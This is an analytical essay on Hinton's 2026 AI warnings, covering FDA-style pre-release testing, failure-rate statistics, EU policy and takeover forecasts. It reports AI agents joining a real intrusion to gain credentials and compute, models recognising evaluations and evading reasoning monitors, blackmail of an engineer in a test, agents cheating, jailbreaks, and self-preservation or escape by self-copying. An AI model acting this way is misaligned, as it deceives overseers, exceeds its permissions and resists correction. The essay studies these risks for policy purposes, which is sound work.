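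Hinton told Channel 4 News it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers, but Kennedy reports that he was not convinced the company should keep developing AI in case China got there first. Hinton asked whether it was better to join a more careful company and hope it wins, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". According to Kennedy, he firmly supports slowing down.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would result in military domination. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between states and may also escape human control, the country that builds it first may not control it either.

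China's cooperation would be hard to win. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports Beijing's hostile reply. To China, a slowdown combined with a chip ban could look like an agreement to stay behind. In December Amodei said he would support a verifiable pause that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Such a pause would be the enforced common rule from the table, but his condition leaves Anthropic free to carry on until China agrees.

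Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long slowdown than a short one. By AISI's measure, open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If only American developers stopped for a year, Chinese companies would probably catch up. But American developers would keep most of their lead if they held each new model back for a few weeks of testing, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject the tests Hinton wants, which resemble those required for medicines.

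## Testing AI models before release as medicines are tested

On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, four weeks before the Chernobyl warning, Hinton described the tests he wants. He said that a company can't simply invent a drug and put it on the market, but has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, through work that costs about a billion dollars. He wants at least as much from AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

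虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended. At present, a developer releases a model, and other people find out whether it is dangerous. Hinton wants the developer to prove to independent experts that the model is safe before releasing it. He compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, and does not want to stop AI. He expects resistance from big AI companies, which tend to support sensible regulation until somebody proposes a specific rule.

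Some reports say Hinton would require developers to prove that a model is safe, and others say he would require them to prove that its benefits outweigh its possible harms. Drug law treats these as the same standard. The FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits "appear to outweigh the known risks", so a cancer drug can be safe despite side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

### How a medicine reaches the market

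Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its results and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to respond and can stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

The FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases of human trials that follow. Phase 1 lasts several months and uses 20 to 100 people to find out how much of the drug the body tolerates. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for as long as two years to provide more information about side effects. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25–30% of those get past phase 3. Only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials therefore complete all three phases.

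The most important trials compare patients who receive the drug with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers usually assign patients at random, so that the drug is the only systematic difference between the groups. A company normally needs two large trials like this before it applies for approval. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or six for a major advance. Monitoring continues after approval because, as the FDA acknowledges, trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects.

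Congress created much of this system in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. Until then, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years*. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the safety data for thalidomide incomplete and refused to approve it, despite pressure from the company. She did not have to show that the drug was harmful. In 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

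Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already supplied it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. About 20,000 patients took it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial, and 17 American babies were born with deformities linked to the drug.

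Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, so he had a bill ready when the thalidomide scandal broke. Congress passed it unanimously. The law barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA had approved it, and required them to prove in controlled trials that it worked. It also required researchers to get informed consent from the people they tested drugs on. Thalidomide is a better precedent for Hinton than Chernobyl because it led to the kind of rule he wants.

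### The product, the dose, the outcome and the comparison group

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. They argue that this works for drugs because regulators can identify the product, see who is testing it and measure the likely harms, all of which are harder with a frontier model.

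An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule wherever a patient takes it, but AI developers and the companies that build products on their models can change a model's behaviour with further training, new instructions or extra tools. The difference can be huge, as OpenAI found when it repeated its hacking tests with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software in place. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its safeguards and tools, and decide which later changes need a new application. Developers could get around an exemption for small changes by splitting a large update into several small ones, but the regulator would never keep up if every change needed approval.

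The nearest equivalents to a drug's dose are how long a model works on a task, how many copies run at once and what they can access. A test of one agent would not have revealed what 1,200 agents with a shared message board could do. Regulators could still raise the dose gradually, as phase 1 drug trials do, by starting with a few users and narrow permissions. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners vetted by the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

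Doctors running a drug trial can use an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of the outcome they care about, which is survival. A model's score on a simulated network similarly stands in for an attack on a real grid or bank. Researchers can compare tumour size with survival in thousands of patients, but no AI system has blacked out a region, so nobody knows what score should cause alarm. Doctors also know to check the liver and the heart, while AI testers may overlook dangers they have not imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

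For some questions, researchers can use a comparison group. They can give a model to one group of novice hackers and ordinary software to another, then see which gets further. But a blackout would also hit people who had never used the model, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Benefits are hard to compare too. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the AI industry, points out that there is no agreed definition of effectiveness for AI. A regulator can judge a blood-pressure pill by whether it lowers blood pressure, but would have to weigh a general-purpose model's help with homework, cancer research and thousands of other tasks against a small chance of a disaster.

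### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model has a probability p of doing something dangerous in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If a model's failure rate p is 1%, it will pass all 300 of 300 tests about 5% of the time. After 300 clean tests, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%, but it could still be close to 1%. After n clean tests, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the chance of passing them all, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3.

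Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Doctors can accept that risk when treating a serious illness, and monitoring after approval may reveal the problem. A widely used AI model needs a much lower failure rate. If people gave it a million long tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily, though most might be minor. Reducing that to one a day would require a failure rate of one in a million, and showing that a model had met it would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

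The price depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, three million tests would cost about $500 million and take more than six months, even with 10,000 running at a time. Hinton's billion dollars would cover this, but the developer would probably have a better model ready by the time the tests finished.

Frequent failures take far fewer test runs to find than rare ones. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and at that rate 20 runs would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem. A fairly small test can therefore catch a model that often oversteps, and that alone would make Hinton's proposal worthwhile. However, the Chernobyl-scale incident he warns of might result from only one failure in a very large number of tasks.

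### Models that recognise a test and attackers who adapt

The 3/n limit holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

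Training rewards a model for behaving well when a program or a person is grading it. The model may learn to behave well in general, or only when it detects signs of grading, such as an oddly neat scenario or a company that doesn't exist. 虎嗅网 reports that Hinton worries about the second possibility, and Carpenter and Ezell listed it in 2024 among the reasons behavioural tests can mislead. It has since become a practical problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's safety report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

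Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make a large test almost useless. If a model recognises 90% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The upper limit that testers can put on its failure rate in ordinary use then rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all 300, none of them show this. Testers usually don't know how many tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

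Tests can also overstate the risk. Agents in the 2026 break-ins often wrote that their targets were simulated, and a model that sincerely believes this may attack when it would otherwise hold back. Testers can reduce both errors by replaying real tasks instead of invented ones, or by examining the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is reliable enough yet for the 3/n limit to hold.

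The tests also have to be independent, but agents that work together influence one another. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone almost always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. A regulator who had tested the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the danger.

AI regulators also face a problem that drug regulators do not, because attackers deliberately look for the cases in which a model fails. Suppose one in 100,000 ways of wording a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. A regulator who tries 300 at random has a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 has a 95% chance, and can then reuse and share the successful wording. In June 2026 another company discovered such a method, called a jailbreak, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after the model's release, as Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before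 Launch*, a proposal for mandatory testing from the think tank Third Way.

### Harm before anyone decides on a release

A model does nothing while it is stored on a disk. 虎嗅网 reports that Hinton thinks the danger starts when a company runs the model to test it, which may be months before the company applies for approval.

In the Hugging Face attack, the research model behind most of the damage was one OpenAI used only internally, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a more awkward case for supporters of government testing. Axios reported on 14 July that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public the previous week, after negotiations and testing with the US Commerce Department. Agents running on Sol joined the attack within days of that release. They lacked the safeguards that customers' versions carry, and government approval of a public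 release would not have required OpenAI to use those safeguards in its own tests.

In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan and his co-author Sam Manning as warning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan wrote a paper with Hinton and others on AI that speeds up its own development.

Drug companies need the FDA's permission before the first human trial as well as before the first sale. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to show, before a risky internal test, that the sandbox is secure and that someone is watching the monitors. That rule would have been more useful in July 2026 than any rule about releases. Carpenter and Ezell consider going further by requiring approval for very large training runs, partly because someone could steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug that is never sold rarely endangers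 anyone.

### The checks that exist in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. In this respect the Act resembles America's first drug law, of 1906, which let the government remove a dangerous medicine from sale but not demand proof of safety beforehand.

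Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, who can stop cooperating at any time. Britain's AISI cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers that far too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year.

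The US government can still block a model. On 12 June, after the Fable 5 jailbreak, it issued an export-control order that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Axios reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating, with no established procedure to follow. Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation preceded the order, and that officials never explained what had changed when they lifted it. He also points out that they took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. A proper approval system would give the government little power it has not already used, but would require it to explain its decisions.

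Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

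These evaluators can see internal use, which a test at release would miss. Six people with access to staff discussions might have noticed in May that agents were leaving one another notes. But comparing the evaluators to bank examiners overstates their independence and power. A bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner looks at, and a regulator with legal powers can act on the findings. Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a warning about it.

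The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would license private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model even during development. Sexton supports the idea of auditors but objects that companies would pay their own, who might approve models without real scrutiny, and that nobody would have to decide before release whether to block a model.

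### Delay, large firms and crime before it happens

Critics of an FDA for AI say that slow drug approval also kills people. The FDA did not approve the beta blocker propranolol until 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that regulators are blamed for approving harmful drugs but rarely for delaying good ones. It also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete after 10 to 15 months.

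Comparing years with months exaggerates the problem, because most of those years go into research and into trials that must wait for patients to get better or worse. The FDA's own review usually takes less than a year, and software tests can run in parallel. A three-week review would take up about 6% of the life of a model that lasts a year. The objection is much stronger against a ten-month review or a demand for millions of tests without a failure. Delay would also hurt defenders, who use the newest models to find and fix flaws. Sexton would therefore give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

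Start-ups and universities often can't pay for lawyers or wait as long for approval as large companies can. If approval cost a billion dollars, only a handful of firms would remain in the market. Regulators could limit this effect by requiring approval only for frontier models, which small companies can rarely afford to train anyway. Carpenter and Ezell even suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. But a regulator that deals with the same few companies every month may come to share their views, and Congress would need to pay the regulator's staff well enough that they don't all leave to work for those companies.

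Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has co-founded several AI companies, objects to judging models by what they can do. Stoica (2026) argues that we don't imprison people just because they could commit a crime, so we shouldn't regulate AI that way. But governments make pilots pass a test before they carry passengers, and an AI model, unlike a person, can be copied a thousand times overnight. Stoica's objection is fair against a rule that would ban every model with hacking skills, since defenders need those skills too. It is weaker against a rule that requires safeguards to match a model's skills.

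### Models beyond the regulator's reach

Unlike a bad batch of pills, an open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. A regulator can prevent harm from these models only before release, which is a reason to test them more strictly than closed ones. The regulator would also have to test them without their safeguards, because users can remove those.

An approval rule in the United States and Europe would do little to stop an attacker from using a foreign open model, which is one of the likelier routes to Hinton's disaster. Drug companies submit to the FDA partly because American pharmacies and insurers will not handle an unapproved medicine. But Moonshot could publish a model in China without American approval, and a hacker planning to attack a power company would not care whether the model was approved. The rule could still delay attackers' access to the most dangerous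 abilities. Open models are some months behind closed ones at hacking, and defenders could use that time to patch their systems if they had early access to the closed models.

Carpenter and Ezell think data-centre operators could help a regulator by reporting undeclared frontier models, because training one takes enough computing power for operators to notice. They also think countries may copy one another's rules. European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American system, although many people had expected drug companies to favour the countries with the weakest standards. Many observers now consider the European system the stricter of the two.

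Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models as the FDA approves drugs may not exist yet, mainly because regulators can't enforce rigorous tests and have no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't regard this as permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop and officials learned what to test for from weaker rules. AI regulators could begin similarly, with compulsory registration and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a serious flaw when the worst harm might come early. The American government gained the power to block a drug before sale only in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, and the power to insist on approval only after thalidomide.

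## The warning of superintelligence within three years

Hinton wants models tested before release, which assumes that people could still stop a model that fails. In Dublin on 13 November 2026, he warned European leaders about AI that nobody might be able to stop, and several outlets reported that such AI could arrive within three years. The three-year figure comes from Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto earlier that week. Hinton's own estimate was ten years, for a different event.

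### Whose estimate it was

The best evidence is a remark Hinton made shortly before the meeting. In *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, a B.T. report based on one in The Telegraph, Sanganee (2026) quotes him as saying he had been telling people that AI might become more intelligent than them within ten years. He then heard Christiano say that "these things" might happen within 18 months, and found that frightening. B.T. ran the quotation under a Danish headline saying that AI will kill us in three years, but Hinton mentions neither three years nor death in the quotation.

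*Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish report published on the night of the meeting, attributes the three-year estimate to Christiano. It adds that he thought people should take the risk seriously even over the next 6 to 12 months. Hinton again recalled his own ten-year estimate and called the shorter period worrying. The report is not very reliable, since it seems to place John Hopfield at the meeting, probably by garbling a reference to the shared Nobel Prize, but it agrees with the Danish quotation about who gave which estimate. KamuSosyal's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanından yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) presents the three years as the Nobel laureate's warning in its headline, but as other experts' forecast in its text.

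The numbers also refer to different events. Hinton's ten years refers to AI becoming more intelligent than people. Christiano's three years refers to a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them. The 18 months comes from Hinton's paraphrase of Christiano, in which "these things" could mean either event. The 18 months doesn't contradict the three years, because a high risk over three years normally includes some risk in the first half of that period. Neither event would necessarily kill anyone, although Sanganee reports that Christiano fears a takeover could cost countless lives.

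What Hinton told the leaders is unclear, because they hold such informal meetings behind closed doors. Sanganee expected him to pass on Christiano's warning. The warning in Burne's headline that humanity could be "toast" gives no date. Hinton may well have mentioned three years or 18 months at the meeting, but there is no good evidence that he adopted either as his own forecast.

### What the leaders discussed and decided

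António Costa, president of the European Council, invited the leaders of the 27 EU member states to an informal meeting on 13 November (*Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, 2026). He sent the invitation on 3 November, the day the Guardian published Hinton's Chernobyl warning. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) reports that he wanted to help the EU "strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governing AI. Sovereignty here means the ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign companies.

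Of the two guests, Arthur Mensch was to discuss Europe's position in the global AI industry, and Hinton was to discuss safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Kalaycı reports that Mensch's session stressed Europe's need to build its own models. Mensch runs a company that builds AI models, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

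The planned spending was on Mensch's subject. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, expected about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing AI. She said Europe's wider technological independence would need €500 billion or more in investment. These were plans, not commitments, and Stanciuc had reported that morning that a dispute over the EU's 2028–2034 budget was holding up the gigafactories.

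On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and promised that the leaders would return to AI in February 2027. Kalaycı reports that they will meet on 5 February at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Hinton's warning therefore led to plans for another discussion, but apparently to no new rule. The EU can still test European models strictly, but building them adds competitors to the race that Hinton blames for much of the danger.

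### How AI could escape human control

Hinton's argument begins with recursive self-improvement. AI systems already help write the code for new models. If they could do the whole job, each model could design a better successor, which would be better still at designing the next. Kennedy reports that Hinton thinks this stage is close and that superintelligence could quickly follow.

He expects AI to surpass people partly because of how it learns. A company can run thousands of copies of one neural network, train each on different data, and combine the resulting changes to their connections, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words, and much of it dies with them. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another of his reasons. A model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that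 contradicts something else it believes, then learn by resolving the contradiction, without any new data.

In that talk, in May 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton was delighted that an AI had that morning proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a field that nobody had thought to use. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody can judge a business plan or a peace treaty as quickly, so AI may improve more slowly at such work.

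In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton explained why he doubts that an AI more intelligent than people would want only what they want and so be harmless. An agent has to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to reach an airport. Two subgoals, gaining more power and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any task. An agent that wants to finish its work can infer that it must keep running, so nobody has to program a survival instinct into it. People who try to limit its power or turn it off then become obstacles to its work.

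Hinton's evidence at the time was a model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. This happened in a test by Anthropic, which had invented the company, the engineer and the compromising emails, and had deliberately left the model few other options. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because the targets were real and some agents joined in to get credentials and computers that the group could share, gaining power as a step towards another goal. Other agents on the same message board refused to join, so the subgoal is not inevitable, and none of the investigations found agents that sought power for its own sake.

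Competition may also shape the goals of AI systems. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton compares AI companies to rival bands of chimpanzees, whose conflicts favoured loyalty to the group and cruelty to outsiders. Hinton thinks a race to build the most capable AI will similarly produce systems that "aren't nice beings towards us". The comparison is loose, because companies also train models to be helpful and customers avoid unpleasant ones. However, customers mostly see how a model treats them rather than how it treats other people.

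The last part of Hinton's argument is that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent. His favourite exception is a baby, which controls its mother because evolution made her care about it. He expects people to lose control of a superintelligence that lacks such care for them. Heren reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* that Hinton compares people facing a superintelligence to three-year-olds facing an adult, who could easily talk them into something. Hogg (2023) reports in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* that, as early as October 2023, Hinton predicted AI would learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off.

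One objection is that intelligence is not the same as power, since voters control politicians and company boards control brilliant engineers. Courts, contracts and armies also help decide who has control, and at present people own the data centres and can cut off their electricity. Hinton could answer that these institutions restrain people of roughly equal intelligence, and that they depend on the overseer understanding what the other party is doing. The objection is therefore strong if an AI is only slightly more capable than people, but it weakens as that gap grows and as people give AI agents control of more money, computers and infrastructure.

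### The comparison with aliens

Kennedy's report introduces the Channel 4 News interview with Hinton's phrase "alien beings". Hinton had been using the comparison for at least three years. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* reports that when he left Google in 2023, he compared AI to aliens who spoke such good English that people had failed to notice their arrival. His point is that fluent speech makes AI seem more like us than it is, because listeners naturally assume that something that talks like a person also has a person's motives.

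The comparison with aliens is misleading in one way, because companies choose how to train their models and can examine and change them, whereas people would have had no part in forming aliens' aims. However, the investigators of the 2026 break-ins could not always work out why the agents behaved as they did.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, rejects the word "beings". Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that AI researchers create "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say. Hinton's argument requires a system that pursues goals effectively, but the system need not feel anything. The urgency therefore remains even if Marcus is right, although Lichtenberg thinks much of it would disappear. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether or not the agents had an inner life. Heren reports that Hinton believes AI is already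 conscious, but the rest of Hinton's argument does not depend on that claim.

### What Hinton thinks could prevent it

Hinton told Kennedy that there were still "a lot of things we could do" to stop AI from exterminating people, but that far too little effort was going into learning how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence. He wants developers to give AI something like a mother's concern for her child. People would not need to overpower a superintelligence that cared about them that way.

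Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Hinton's suggestions include choosing training data as carefully as parents choose what a child reads, and trying many approaches in the hope that one produces "better beings". He has also called for international institutes that would study only how to make AI benevolent. He thinks rival countries could cooperate on this even while they compete elsewhere, because none of them wants AI to take over. Such cooperation seems realistic for basic research, though a government might hesitate to share a method that also revealed how its best models work.

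These suggestions separate Hinton from people who think disaster is unavoidable, but they also make his warning harder to test. If people take precautions and no takeover happens, he can credit the precautions. Even if nobody takes them, the absence of a takeover would not prove him wrong, because he gave a takeover only a "significant chance".

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the part of the argument that outsiders can check now. The important question is whether each model shortens the time needed to build the next. If the next model takes t months, and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time before it, the total for an endless series of models is

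t / (1 − q)

If the next AI model takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the whole series takes 36 months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the series takes 120 months. This calculation is far too simple, because chips, electricity and long experiments would stop the process well before the end of the series. But it shows how two people who both expect AI to speed up its own development can disagree about whether a transformation is three years away or ten.

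A large contribution from AI doesn't guarantee this kind of acceleration. If writing code takes up 30% of the 12 months and AI cuts that to nothing, the next model takes 8.4 months, and so does every later one, because the remaining work goes no faster. For development to keep accelerating, each new model has to take over more of the work or do it faster.

That may explain what Google DeepMind reported in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

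In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The conflict is partly about definitions, since Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps to build its successors, a much weaker claim than the process without human intervention that Kennedy describes. But even the weaker claim is hard to reconcile with a report that credited computing power and organisation. The situation may have changed in six weeks, or the chief of an AI company may be more willing than its analysts to praise its products.

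The October report deserves more weight because it relies on measurements, but it covers only one company, and Dario Amodei had said in September that AI was advancing much faster mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Strong evidence shows that AI does much of the work, but evidence conflicts on whether this is accelerating research. Neither Amodei nor Kavukcuoglu described an AI that builds its successor alone.

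### How forecasts differ

Christiano is at the early end of the range. According to *'Sock puppets'*, he worries about reward hacking, in which models learn to game their grading instead of helping people.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, the day of the Dublin meeting, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced an earlier forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil, who took part in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects a longer wait. The most distant dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

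| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Hinton | November 2026 | AI becomes more intelligent than people | Perhaps within ten years |
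| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

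Christiano's event could come before Patel's, because an AI system wouldn't have to match the best poets and tax lawyers to take over. Great skill at hacking and persuasion, multiplied across many copies, might be enough. So someone could reasonably fear a takeover by 2029 without expecting AI to excel at everything by then.

The panel's milestone sounds easier than Patel's because the 90th percentile is below the best expert, yet its date is nearly 20 years later. The word "every" may explain some of the gap, since one lagging occupation would delay the milestone. The panel also answered before the summer, when Amodei says progress accelerated, and before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind. Its members might give earlier dates now. Even so, disagreement this wide among well-informed people is a good reason to distrust any single predicted year.

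Erdil's two answers show that a forecaster whose median is 2040 can still see a one-in-five chance of an extremely fast change before 2029. That early chance matters more than the median for a government deciding how much to spend on precautions.

### How Hinton's estimate has changed

Before 2023, Hinton thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further. He abandoned this view when he left Google. Taylor (2023) reported in May that Hinton thought AI was close to overtaking people and feared a "nightmare scenario" of chatbots that seek power. Hinton posted the same month that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

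By July 2025 Hinton was worried that the inventor Ray Kurzweil might be right about 2029, according to Digital Watch. It describes 2029 as a date for superintelligence, though Kurzweil is better known for predicting human-level AI for that year. A month later Hinton told CNN that 5 to 20 years was still a reasonable bet. In November 2026 he said perhaps ten years.

The range Hinton gave in 2023 corresponds to 2028 to 2043. "Within ten years" from November 2026 means by late 2036. The early end of his range has therefore hardly moved since 2023; mainly, he now mentions the late end less. He made his large revision in 2023. His reaction to Christiano's forecast of 18 months suggests that he may be about to revise his estimate again, although he could be frightened by the forecast without accepting it.

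Hinton's estimate of the danger has not risen as his predicted date for superintelligence has moved closer. In July 2025 he agreed that he saw about a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Lichtenberg gives his view in mid-2026 as 10–20% within 30 years, which is no higher and covers a longer period. If superintelligence is coming sooner, one would expect the risk over a fixed period to rise. Hinton told the 2025 interviewer that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", and they are best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

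### Why a takeover differs from a blackout

A broken power grid does not resist repair, but an AI system that expected to be switched off would have a reason to prevent the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading someone to leave it running. Backups, spare transformers and emergency loans from a central bank help people recover from a failure of the grid or the payment system, but after an AI takeover people would no longer be in charge of the recovery.

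People can also learn from blackouts. Engineers studied the Iberian failure and changed how they manage voltage, and forecasters can estimate the chance of another from the thin historical record. There is no such record for takeovers, and after a first one people might have no chance to prevent a second. If 2027 ends without a large AI-caused disaster, that will count against Hinton's Chernobyl forecast but provide very little evidence about superintelligence.

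Hinton's hope that a recoverable disaster would make governments act in time connects the two warnings. At the pace of the treaties that followed Chernobyl, a disaster on the last day of 2027 would lead to a reporting treaty in about May 2028 and a safety treaty in early 2036. If Christiano's figure of 18 months were right, the danger could arrive before either treaty. Three years would leave time for the reporting treaty but not the safety treaty, and Hinton's ten years would leave just enough time for both.

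## Whether humanity would have been better off without AI

In his Guardian interview of 3 November 2026, Hinton said of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." TechRadar used these words as its headline. Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, reports that in the same answer Hinton said AI could lead to a wonderful future. He expected people to find out within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether they could manage the risks. If they could not, he foresaw mass unemployment, "a huge gap between rich and poor" and "society being torn apart".

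### A bad result and a bad decision

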